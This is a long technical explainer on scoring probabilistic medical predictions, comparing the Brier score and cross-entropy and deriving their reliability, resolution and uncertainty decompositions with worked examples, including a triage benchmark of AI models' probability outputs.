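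Cross-entropy also depends on the direction of the error. A model that predicts 1.9% for everyone is off by the same 0.9 percentage points as the one that predicts 0.1%, so the two have the same expected Brier score. Its expected cross-entropy is only 0.0026 nats above the minimum, less than a fifth of the increase for the underestimate. Overestimates do not always produce the smaller increase, however. A prediction of 10%, ten times too high, raises expected cross-entropy by 0.071 nats, five times as much as the prediction that is ten times too low.

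### A triage study in which the scores disagree

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that beat a simple baseline on one score and lost to it on the other. The researchers tested five AI models on CARE-Bench, a set of reconstructed cases in which patient information arrives in stages. At each stage, or decision point, the model divides its probability among four actions: ask for clarification, recommend self-care, recommend nonurgent care, or recommend urgent care. The outcome is the action the benchmark lists as correct, so the study did not measure what happened to any patient. The main test set has 135 decision points from 62 cases.

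One of the models, Jev, is built to return probabilities over a list of options. The others are general-purpose language models, which the researchers asked to write down four probabilities, with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. The label-frequency baseline gives the same probabilities for every patient. These are the shares of the four actions in a separate set of 609 decision points, which were 27% for clarification, 18% for self-care, 36% for nonurgent care and 19% for urgent care. A uniform baseline gives 25% to each action.

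The Brier scores in the table add up the squared errors for all four actions, so the uniform baseline scores 0.75. To calculate calibration error, the study groups predictions into ten bins and takes the average gap between the probability of the model's top action and how often that action was correct. The study reports log loss only for Jev and the two baselines.

| Model or baseline | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | Accuracy |
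|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.610 | 1.371 | 0.226 | 53% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.630 | – | 0.133 | 57% |
| GPT Sol | 0.632 | – | 0.241 | 60% |
| GPT Luna | 0.667 | – | 0.203 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.793 | – | 0.317 | 49% |
| Label frequencies | 0.730 | 1.347 | 0.009 | 36% |
| Uniform | 0.750 | 1.386 | – | 27% |

Jev had the best Brier score of the five models, 0.610, which was clearly better than the label frequencies' 0.730. Its log loss was slightly worse than theirs, 1.371 to 1.347. Most likely, Jev was usually closer to the correct answer but gave it a very low probability at some decision points. Few such points would be needed, because the difference of 0.024 adds up to about 3.2 nats over 135 decision points, and giving a single correct action 1% instead of 25% adds that much. The researchers clipped probabilities at 10⁻¹⁵, and one correct action at that floor would have added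 about ten times the whole difference.

Missed requests for clarification may be responsible. Clarification was the correct action at 37 of the 135 decision points, and Jev chose it at only 3 of them. Predicting the label frequencies always gives clarification a probability of 27%, so the loss at each of these points is 1.31 nats.

The baseline also had the lowest calibration error, 0.009, compared with 0.133 to 0.317 for the five models. It gives nonurgent care a probability of 36% at every decision point, and nonurgent care was correct at 36% of them. The baseline is almost perfectly calibrated even though it uses no information about the patient, so anyone who chose by calibration error alone would have picked it over all five models.

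The sample is too small to establish much more. Jev's Brier score was 18.7% better than the uniform baseline's, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 31.1%, which corresponds to scores between about 0.71 and 0.52. The scores of DeepSeek Flash, GPT Sol and GPT Luna lie inside that range, and the study has no paired intervals for the differences between models. Gemini's interval runs from 21.5% worse than uniform to 9.2% better. The researchers rightly resampled whole cases, because decision points from the same patient are not independent, so the intervals reflect 62 cases more than 135 observations. The study gives no interval for log loss, and Jev could easily have scored worse than the label frequencies by chance.

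Jev's lead on the Brier score is a little more secure, because it recurred in other data. Jev also had the lowest Brier score of the five models on the benchmark's other two public sets, at 0.615 and 0.607. On 453 conversations about emergency referral from HealthBench, a different benchmark, it scored 0.299, slightly lower than GPT Sol's 0.306. The researchers had already seen the labels and earlier results when they planned the analysis, and they describe it as exploratory.

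In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked Jev only whether the information was sufficient to recommend care, using two formats with the same wording. With a cut-off of 50%, both formats caught 36 of the 37 points that needed clarification, with 54 and 53 false alarms among the other 98. The decisions were almost the same, but the Brier scores, now calculated for one probability, were 0.276 and 0.215. A constant estimate of 27% that clarification was needed would have scored 0.199. Asking the question directly made Jev far better at noticing missing information, but its probabilities still scored worse than the constant estimate.

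### The case for each score

Supporters of cross-entropy criticize how the Brier score handles very low risks. *The problem with the Brier score* describes rare events for which the Brier score ranks a forecast of almost zero above a reasonable estimate, and concludes that nobody should use the score to choose between forecasts. This conclusion goes too far because the objection, like Hoessly's example, concerns only the ranking of two wrong predictions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the narrower and more convincing recommendation to use the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, as it could for a test that lets doctors send patients home without further checks.

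Cross-entropy may also be better at separating models that are already very good. *The Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)* (2018) reports simulations of flawed classifiers for an astronomical classification contest. Cross-entropy reacted more strongly than the Brier score to every flaw tested, and the difference was greatest when the starting classifier was perfect.

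Other arguments start from general principles. *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification* (Benedetti, 2010) derives the log score from three requirements: additivity, strict properness and locality, which means that the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) also defends locality and notes that only the log score combines it with strict properness. Locality matters only for models with more than two classes, because with two outcomes the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. If two models both gave a 50% probability that a tumour was benign, and it was, their log penalties are equal, but their Brier penalties also depend on how they divided the remaining 50% among the types of cancer. *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) derives the quadratic score, which is the Brier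 score, from four other requirements. These derivations show what each score assumes, but they don't establish which one a medical researcher should use.

The main practical argument for the Brier score is that no single patient can add more than 1/n to it. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) reports a version of the Brier score alongside log loss so that a few large errors do not receive too much emphasis. Dankwa, Plummer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, mention the criticism that the log score is too sensitive to negligible differences between small probabilities. They also note that the Brier score is not sensitive enough to changes in extreme predictions.

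Robustness matters most when some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose the true risk of a disease is 0.1% and a model correctly predicts this for everyone, but 1% of healthy patients have the diagnosis in their records by mistake. The recorded frequency is then about 1.1%, so both scores favour a model that predicts 1.1%, even though this overstates the true risk. The correct model's expected Brier score is about 1% above the lowest possible one, and its expected cross-entropy is 27% above. This is almost the same pattern as in the rare-disease example, where the model's predictions were wrong, so researchers cannot distinguish the two situations from the score alone. They can often do so by checking the records of the few patients who contribute most to cross-entropy.

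Dankwa and colleagues worked with imperfect outcomes of this kind. They trained five types of model to estimate the probability of infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that can cause cancer, from the levels of 12 antibodies. Their reference was another blood test, immunoblot, which in one earlier evaluation correctly classified 51 of 52 infected patients but only 55 of 64 uninfected ones. In cross-validation on 498 people, with the data split into ten parts, a tree-based model called BART had the best Brier score (0.0746, against 0.0765 for elastic net, a form of logistic regression). Elastic net had the best log score (0.2441, against 0.2454 for BART). These gaps are much smaller than the variation between the ten parts, so little can be concluded from the two scores favouring different models.

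Among 922 people who developed stomach cancer, BART had the best Brier score (0.0745) and the best log score (0.2313). But 93.5% of these people tested positive, and giving everyone that probability would have produced a Brier score of 0.061 and a log score of 0.241. BART was therefore worse than the prevalence-only forecast on the Brier score and better on the log score, the reverse of Jev's result in the triage study. The comparison puts BART at a disadvantage, because 76% of its training group tested positive and nobody could have known the higher figure in advance. BART does better on both scores than a forecast of 76% for everyone.

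*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) concludes that the choice of score should reflect the task. In medicine, the task includes the harm done by each kind of error and the prevalence where doctors will use the model, and neither standard score accounts for these. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes adjusted log scores that allow for unequal harms and uncertain prevalence. The standard scores both use the same predictions and outcomes, so researchers can calculate both without collecting more data. If the scores rank the models differently, a few confident errors are a likely cause, and researchers can start by checking those patients' records.

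## How a score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Two very different models can get the same Brier score. One may report risks that don't match how often the event happens, while the other's risks are accurate but hardly differ between patients. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that separates these faults from each other and from the difficulty of the prediction task:

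Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The identity is exact for a model that reports a limited number of distinct risks, so that many patients share each one. (If nearly every patient has a different risk, evaluators usually group similar risks first, and the terms then add up to the score of the grouped risks, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out.)

### An example with 1,000 patients

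Suppose a model reports only three risks: 5%, 20% and 60%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The model's predicted risk is correct for the largest group, 5 percentage points too low for the middle group and 15 points too high for the smallest. Its average predicted risk is 15%, the same as the prevalence, because the two errors cancel. Comparing only the averages would miss both errors.

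### Deriving the identity

Let nₖ be the number of patients to whom the model gives the risk pₖ, and let fₖ be the observed frequency of the event among them. The whole sample has n patients and a prevalence of π.

Start with one group. A share fₖ of its patients had the event, and each of them adds (1 − pₖ)². The others each add pₖ². The group's mean penalty is therefore

fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

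The algebra is the same as for the expected score of a single patient, with the observed frequency in place of the true risk. For the patients at 60%, it gives 0.15² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.27.

Next, average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the patients:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/n) fₖ(1 − fₖ).

The first sum is the reliability term. The second depends on how the model grouped the patients, although it doesn't contain the predicted risks.

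The last step splits the second sum. Since fₖ(1 − fₖ) = fₖ − fₖ², it needs the weighted averages of fₖ and fₖ². The average of fₖ is the prevalence, π. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so the average of fₖ² is π² + Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − π)². The second sum is therefore

π(1 − π) − Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − π)²,

which is uncertainty minus resolution. In full,

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − π)² + π(1 − π).

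For the 1,000 patients, the terms are:

- Reliability: 0.6 × 0² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.0030
- Resolution: 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.0180
- Uncertainty: 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275

The Brier score should therefore be 0.0030 − 0.0180 + 0.1275 = 0.1125. Adding up the squared errors directly gives 30 × 0.95² + 570 × 0.05² = 28.5 for the first group, 75 × 0.8² + 225 × 0.2² = 57 for the second and 45 × 0.4² + 55 × 0.6² = 27 for the third. The total is 112.5, or 0.1125 per patient.

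*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) shows that the three terms can also be calculated from the Brier scores of three forecasts for the same patients. The model's own forecast scores 0.1125. A recalibrated forecast, which replaces each predicted risk with the observed frequency in its group (5%, 25% or 45%), scores 0.1095. The prevalence-only forecast scores 0.1275. Reliability is the model's score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the prevalence-only score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the prevalence-only score.

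The reliability term is thus the amount by which this recalibration would improve the score on these same patients.

Siegert also argues that the average frequency is often a poor reference forecast, because forecasters may already have a better one. In an example that applies a different score to forecasts of European summer temperatures, replacing the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous summer cut the resolution term by nearly half and left reliability unchanged. A hospital could likewise use its current risk model as the reference. The resolution term would then measure how much a new model, once recalibrated, improves on current practice.

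### What raises and lowers each term

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite its name. It is 0 when the predicted risk equals the observed frequency in every group, and it rises with the square of the gap between them. In the example, the patients at 60% are a tenth of the sample but account for three quarters of the term.

Higher resolution is better, so the identity subtracts it. Resolution is 0 when every group has the same observed frequency, grows as the frequencies move away from the prevalence, and can't exceed the uncertainty term. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) describes resolution as perfect when it equals uncertainty, which requires that in each group either every patient has the event or none does. The model in the example reaches 14% of this maximum. Few medical models could come close, because patients with the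 same recorded information usually have different outcomes.

Resolution depends on which patients the model groups together, not on the risks it reports for them. If the model reported 15%, 40% and 80% for the same three groups, resolution would still be 0.0180. It would not change even if the model reported 60% for the 600 patients at lowest risk and 5% for the 100 at highest risk, although the c-statistic would fall from 0.76 to 0.24.

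Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, uses an extreme case to argue that resolution deserves more attention. One market analyst gives prices either a 20% or a 70% chance of rising and is perfectly calibrated. Another says 20% only when prices go on to rise and 70% only when they don't. Yates thinks a smart investor should prefer the second. That is true for an investor who has studied the analyst's record and can translate the forecasts, but a doctor who took such numbers at face value would treat the wrong patients.

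The uncertainty term depends only on the prevalence and rises as it approaches 50%, so a high or low value doesn't count for or against a model. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The disease was present in 10% of the first one's patients and 45% of the second one's, which makes the uncertainty terms 0.09 and 0.2475. Subtracting these from the scores leaves +0.04 and −0.0175. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than someone who gave every patient the prevalence as their probability, while the second did better despite the worse Brier score.

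A model beats the prevalence-only forecast exactly when its resolution exceeds its reliability term. The scaled Brier score equals (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty, which is 0.015/0.1275, or 0.12, in the example.

### Better calibration with a worse score

The table compares several forecasts for the same 1,000 patients. Uncertainty is 0.1275 for all of them.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
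|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated: 5%, 25%, 45% | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.1095 |
| Original: 5%, 20%, 60% | 0.0030 | 0.0180 | 0.1125 |
| Lower two groups merged: 11.7%, 45% | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.1175 |
| Constant: 15% | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| Inflated: 15%, 40%, 80% | 0.0250 | 0.0180 | 0.1345 |

The constant forecast of 15% is perfectly calibrated in this sample, because 15% of the patients had the event. It still scores worse than the original model, which is miscalibrated in two of its three groups. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't show better calibration. The forecast with two merged groups is a less artificial example. It is calibrated and partly informative, but treating 900 patients alike raises its Brier score more than miscalibration raises the original model's.

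The inflated forecast separates the patients as well as the original does, but its reliability term exceeds its resolution, so using its risks unchanged is worse than giving everyone 15%. Recalibration would lower its score from 0.1345 to 0.1095. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibration can improve only the reliability term. It can't help the constant forecast, which gives every patient the same risk.

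Models with equal Brier scores can also differ greatly in calibration. For the simulated patients with evenly spread risks, Hoessly compared two other faulty models. One added 10 percentage points to every risk, up to a limit of 100%. The other added or subtracted 10 points at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for the true risks. But the first model's average prediction was 9.5 points too high, while the second's was correct.

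Murphy's terms explain the tie. The first model gives different predictions to patients with different true risks, but the predictions are wrong, so almost all of its extra penalty is in the reliability term. The second model predicts 50% for some patients whose true risk is 40% and for others whose true risk is 60%. About half of them will have the event, so the prediction is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the two groups. Except near 0% and 100%, the second model's random errors reduce resolution instead of raising the reliability term. A calculation from the simulation's set-up attributes only about an eighth of its extra penalty to miscalibration.

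Miscalibration cancelled out an advantage in resolution in a comparison of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, on 86 days in 2016. Dimitriadis and colleagues made the comparison using a recalibration method that never reverses the order of the forecasts.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's ensemble | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |
| Same ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
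| Logistic, from past data | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |

Uncertainty was 0.244, which is the Brier score that a constant forecast of the observed rain frequency would have received. One of the world's leading weather models scored worse than this. Its resolution was higher than the corrected version's, but its reliability term was more than three times as large. With only 86 days of data, some of these differences could be due to chance.

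Yates complained that researchers who studied physicians' probability judgements looked almost entirely at calibration, and cited the meteorologist Frederick Sanders in support. After years of research on weather forecasts, Sanders had concluded that removing all miscalibration would not make forecasters much more skilful. This conclusion may not hold for medical models, because weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, while a hospital may adopt a model fitted to quite different patients.

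Judging miscalibration by its share of the total score can also be misleading. In the example, the reliability term is less than 3% of the Brier score, mainly because the uncertainty term is so large. But it is a sixth of the resolution term, so miscalibration cancels a sixth of what the model gains by separating patients.

### Other proper scores

The same split works for every strictly proper score. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg showed this for yes-or-no outcomes in 1982, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended it to outcomes with more than two classes.

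Let s(p, q) be the expected score of a prediction p when the event has probability q. The score's entropy is e(q) = s(q, q), the expected score of the correct prediction. Its divergence is d(p, q) = s(p, q) − e(q), the average extra penalty for predicting p instead. For a strictly proper score, the divergence is 0 if p = q and positive otherwise. Bröcker's result, written with observed frequencies, is

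mean score = Σ (nₖ/n) d(pₖ, fₖ) − Σ (nₖ/n) d(π, fₖ) + e(π).

The terms are again reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and the proof follows the earlier one. A group's mean score is s(pₖ, fₖ), which by definition equals d(pₖ, fₖ) + e(fₖ). By the same definition, e(fₖ) equals s(π, fₖ) − d(π, fₖ). Because s(π, fₖ) is a linear function of fₖ, its average over the groups equals its value at the average frequency π, which is s(π, π) = e(π).

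For the Brier score, the divergence is (p − q)² and the entropy is q(1 − q), which gives back Murphy's identity. For cross-entropy, they are the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the entropy H from the previous section:

cross-entropy = Σ (nₖ/n) KL(fₖ‖pₖ) − Σ (nₖ/n) KL(fₖ‖π) + H(π).

In the example, the 20% group's divergence is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.80) = 0.0074 nats. The group makes up 30% of the patients, so it adds 0.3 × 0.0074 = 0.0022 nats to the reliability term. The table shows what each group adds under the two scores.

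| Predicted risk | Reliability, Brier | Reliability, log | Resolution, Brier | Resolution, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 0.0304 |
| 20% | 0.00075 | 0.0022 | 0.0030 | 0.0102 |
| 60% | 0.00225 | 0.0046 | 0.0090 | 0.0255 |
| Total | 0.0030 | 0.0068 | 0.0180 | 0.0661 |

The logarithmic uncertainty term is H(0.15) = 0.4227 nats, so the total is 0.0068 − 0.0661 + 0.4227 = 0.3634 nats. Averaging the logarithmic penalties of the 1,000 patients gives the same figure. The two sets of terms have different units, so comparing them does not show that the model is more miscalibrated under one score than under the other.

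The 5% group supplies a third of the resolution under the Brier score and 46% under cross-entropy, because cross-entropy gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. A model used mainly to identify patients at very low risk will therefore tend to look better on the cross-entropy terms, if the low risks it predicts are correct.

If they are wrong, the logarithmic reliability term can become very large or infinite. Resolution can't always compensate, because it never exceeds H(π). This also clarifies the triage study in the previous section, where the model Jev beat the label frequencies on the Brier score but lost to them on log loss. No constant forecast can score better than the uncertainty term, so Jev's reliability term must have been larger than its resolution under log loss and smaller under the Brier score.

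Bröcker also proves that discarding information never raises resolution under any strictly proper score. The merged forecast in the earlier table discards information, because it can be calculated from the original model's risks but they can't be recovered from it. Merging lowered the resolution from 0.0180 to 0.0100. A more informative model can still have a worse total score if it is badly enough calibrated. When neither model's forecasts can be calculated from the other's, Bröcker thinks it plausible that the ranking will depend on the scoring rule.

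### Different names for the terms

Meteorologists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have named these quantities separately. The table gives their values for the 1,000 patients under the Brier score.

| Quantity | Other names | Value | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Miscalibration (MCB), calibration loss, reliability-in-the-small | 0.0030 | Lower |
| Resolution | Discrimination (DSC), Murphy resolution | 0.0180 | Higher |
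| Uncertainty − resolution | Refinement loss, Sanders resolution | 0.1095 | Lower |
| Uncertainty | Outcome variance | 0.1275 | Neither |

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the names miscalibration for reliability and discrimination for resolution. Their terms equal Murphy's when the observed frequency never falls as the predicted risk rises, which is the case in the example. Their discrimination term is in units of the score and is not the c-statistic.

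Stopping after the second step of the derivation splits the score into two terms, calibration loss and refinement loss. In the example, the Brier score is the sum of a calibration loss of 0.0030 and a refinement loss of 0.1095. Refinement loss is the part of the score that would remain after recalibration. It combines pure chance with any differences in true risk between patients in the same group. It also changes with prevalence, because it includes the uncertainty term.

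Sanders called this quantity "resolution" in the 1960s, ten years before Murphy used the word for a quantity that is better when higher. "Sharpness" is also ambiguous. Bröcker mentions it as another name for Murphy's resolution (0.0180 in the example), while *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) uses it for the 0.1095. The same paper also describes a split in which "refinement" is the variance of the predicted risks (0.0270) and "discrimination" is the part of that variance explained by the outcome (0.0035). A reader who finds one of these words in a paper should check the formula, or at least whether the term is added or subtracted.

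### The Yates decomposition

Yates split the Brier score in another way, using only averages, variances and a covariance:

Brier score = π(1 − π) + Var(p) − 2 Cov(p, y) + (mean(p) − π)².

This version works unchanged even when a model gives every patient a different predicted risk. The last term is the squared difference between the average predicted risk and the prevalence. The covariance equals π(1 − π) times the difference between the average predicted risk of patients with the event and that of patients without it. In the example, these averages are 29.0% and 12.5%, so the covariance is 0.0210. The predicted risks have a variance of 0.0270, and their average equals the prevalence, so the score is 0.1275 + 0.0270 − 0.0420 + 0 = 0.1125.

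The variance and covariance are hard to interpret separately. Spreading out the predictions raises their variance, which worsens the score, but a model that gave everyone the same risk would have no covariance with the outcomes. Hebling Vieira rearranges the formula into three terms that are never negative, one of which penalizes any difference between the standard deviations of the predictions and the outcomes. This term can mislead in medicine, because even the best forecast varies less than the outcomes unless they are fully predictable. Recalibrating the example model improves its Brier score from 0.1125 to 0.1095 but raises this "variance mismatch" from 0.037 to 0.050.

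*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (Nakatani and Hashimoto, 2026) applies the Yates formula to the difference between two models. UDAM stands for uncertainty, dispersion, alignment and mean bias. When both models predict for the same patients, the uncertainty terms cancel. Three terms remain: the difference in squared average error (mean bias), the difference in variance (dispersion) and minus twice the difference in covariance (alignment). Researchers can calculate all three without knowing anyone's true risk.

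Nakatani and Hashimoto used records of 69,973 patients with diabetes from US hospitals, 9.0% of whom were readmitted within 30 days. They fitted three models to two thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining 23,325. The Brier scores were 0.07984 for LASSO (a logistic regression that shrinks its coefficients), 0.07991 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.08009 for a random forest. The c-statistics were also nearly the same, between 0.618 and 0.621. The table gives the differences between the models in units of 0.0001, so a positive total means the first model scored worse.

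| Comparison | Mean bias | Dispersion | Alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic − LASSO | 0.00 | 2.37 | −1.66 | 0.71 |
| Logistic − forest | −0.25 | −4.93 | 3.39 | −1.78 |
| LASSO − forest | −0.25 | −7.30 | 5.06 | −2.50 |

In the last comparison, the forest's predicted risks varied more than LASSO's, which added 7.30 units to the forest's score. They also had a higher covariance with the outcome, which subtracted 5.06. The models differed more clearly in these two components than in total score, because the 95% intervals for both components exclude zero, while the interval for the total difference, from −5.12 to 0.13, just includes it.

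Opposing terms like these can arise because a change in the spread of the predictions usually changes their covariance with the outcome too. The terms also oppose each other in the 1,000-patient example, where the original model has a dispersion difference of 0.0090 and an alignment difference of −0.0060 compared with its recalibrated version. The total difference of 0.0030 is all miscalibration. The forest may also have been miscalibrated. Nakatani and Hashimoto report calibration slopes of 0.88 for LASSO, 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.71 for the forest, where a slope below 1 suggests that predicted risks are too extreme.

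The differences were tiny in absolute terms, but so was the models' skill. At a prevalence of 9.0%, predicting the prevalence for everyone gives a score of about 0.0817, and LASSO improved on that by only about 0.0018. The forest's improvement was roughly a seventh smaller. The Yates terms can't show how much of this loss was due to miscalibration, because they don't include the observed frequency at each predicted risk.

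## How the reliability term is estimated from data

Murphy's identity uses the observed frequency of the event at each predicted risk. Most models give almost every patient a different risk, so too few patients share a risk to estimate that frequency. Treating each patient as a separate group doesn't help, because the observed frequency is then 1 if the patient has the event and 0 otherwise. The reliability term becomes the mean of (p − y)², which is the whole Brier score, and resolution rises to its maximum, the uncertainty term. Even a model that predicted every patient's true risk would therefore appear badly miscalibrated and perfectly informative.

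Evaluators pool patients with similar predicted risks to estimate the calibration curve, c(p), which is the frequency of the event among patients whose predicted risk is p. They can use bins, a smooth curve or isotonic regression, and the estimated reliability term depends on which they choose.

### Bins of equal width or equal size

The evaluator first groups patients into bins by predicted risk. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0% to 100% into equal intervals, for example ten. For equal-sized bins, the evaluator sorts the patients by predicted risk and cuts the list into typically five or ten groups of the same size. Each bin k contains nₖ of the n patients and has an average predicted risk, p̄ₖ, and an observed frequency of the outcome, fₖ. The reliability term is Σ (nₖ/n)(p̄ₖ − fₖ)².

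Equal-width and equal-sized bins both assume that the patients in a bin are similar enough for one average to represent them. If most patients have risks below 10%, ten equal-width bins put most patients in the first bin, while ten equal-sized bins may put risks of 15% and 90% together in the last. Some evaluators use the midpoint of the bin instead of the average predicted risk. This can make correct predictions look wrong, because patients with a correctly predicted risk of 2% in a bin from 0% to 10% are treated as if their predicted risk were 5%.

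The number of bins can greatly change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one of the rain forecasts for Niamey with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different reliability diagrams. Bins holding equal numbers of forecasts were also unstable, usually because several forecasts with the same value fell at a boundary. This instability also affects the reliability term. With a fixed number of bins, the estimated curve generally stays wrong even with unlimited data. The best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so it roughly doubles when there are eight times as many patients.

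### How a coarse bin hides error

Suppose a model gives 50 patients a risk of 10% and another 50 a risk of 30%. All 100 have a true risk of 20%, and ten in each group have the event. With a separate bin for each group, both predictions are 10 percentage points off and the reliability term is 0.1² = 0.01. With one bin for everyone, the underestimates and overestimates cancel, so the average predicted risk equals the observed frequency of 20% and the reliability term is 0.

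If the evaluator uses each bin's average predicted risk, merging two bins can lower the reliability term but can't raise it, because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares.

Coarse bins also break Murphy's identity. The Brier score of these 100 predictions is 0.17, but the three terms for a single bin add up to 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, found what was missing. Within a bin, the mean squared error equals the squared average error plus the variance of the individual errors, p − y. That variance is

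Var(p) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(p, y).

The variance of the outcomes, Var(y), is fₖ(1 − fₖ), which already appears in Murphy's identity as uncertainty minus resolution. The other two parts are new, and averaging them over the bins gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance,

where the covariance term includes the factor of two. Both new terms are 0 if every patient in a bin has the same predicted risk.

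The table puts all 100 patients in one bin. The first column describes the model above. In the second column, the predictions are the same but correct, so 5 of the patients given a 10% risk and 15 of those given a 30% risk have the event.

| One bin for all 100 patients | True risks all 20% | True risks 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
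| Within-bin variance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Within-bin covariance | 0 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The three traditional terms are the same in both columns, although the single bin hides miscalibration in the first and resolution in the second. Stephenson and colleagues saw the second pattern in 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the three-term sum exceeded the true Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25%. They left open whether the sum always exceeds the true score, but in the first column it does not.

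One suggestion is to add the within-bin terms to resolution, because a one-to-one recalibration of the forecasts can't easily remove them. The combined term changed much less with the number of bins. In the first column, however, the combined term would be −0.01, so the hidden miscalibration would look like a failure to separate patients. The extra terms make the sum exact, but the reliability term is still 0 when it should be 0.01.

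### Smooth calibration curves

A smooth curve has no bin boundaries. Medical researchers often fit one with loess, which estimates the frequency separately at each predicted risk. To estimate it at 20%, loess takes a fixed share of the patients, those with predicted risks nearest 20%, and fits a line or a parabola to their outcomes of 0 and 1. The closest patients get the most weight. The fitted value at 20% is the estimated frequency. After repeating this at every patient's predicted risk p to get the estimated frequency c(p), the evaluator can estimate the reliability term as the mean of (p − c(p))².

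Another option is a logistic regression with a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. Both loess and splines assume that the frequency changes gradually as the predicted risk rises. The user chooses the share of patients in each local fit and the shape of that fit for loess, or the number and position of the knots for a spline. Both methods can use the predicted risk itself or its log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which are undefined for a prediction of 0% or 100%.

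These settings can create error of their own. A simulation in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used loess that fitted parabolas to 75% of the patients at a time. The researchers smoothed the true risks instead of the outcomes, which removed the effect of chance, but loess could not follow the curve exactly. Even a model that reported the true risks therefore had a small calibration error. With real outcomes, chance adds an upward bias. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) tests corrections for this bias.

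A smooth curve also gives two possible reliability terms. One is the mean squared gap between p and c(p). The other is Siegert's difference between the scores of the original and the recalibrated risks. They can differ, and the second can be negative if the curve fits the outcomes worse than the original risks.

### Isotonic regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues instead recommend isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes and leaves the user nothing to choose. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm starts with each patient's outcome, in order of predicted risk. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value is higher than the next. The table shows the result for eight invented patients.

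| Predicted risk | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted frequency | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The patient with a predicted risk of 15% had the event and the next two did not, so the algorithm pools all three and gives them a frequency of one third. It pools the patients at 40% and 60% for the same reason. The Brier score is 0.203 for the predicted risks and 0.146 for the fitted frequencies, so the reliability term is the difference, 0.057. With only eight patients, most of that difference could be due to chance.

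Each flat stretch is in effect a bin whose boundaries come from the data. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a true risk of 20%, isotonic regression produces one flat stretch at 20%. The reliability term is still 0.01, because the method compares the score of the patients' individual predicted risks (0.17) with the score of the fitted frequency (0.16). It counts the within-bin terms as miscalibration, while Stephenson and colleagues count them as resolution.

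The terms estimated by isotonic regression add up exactly to the total score, and neither reliability nor resolution can be negative. The fitted curve is the best non-decreasing curve for every proper score, so one fit gives the reliability term for both the Brier score and cross-entropy.

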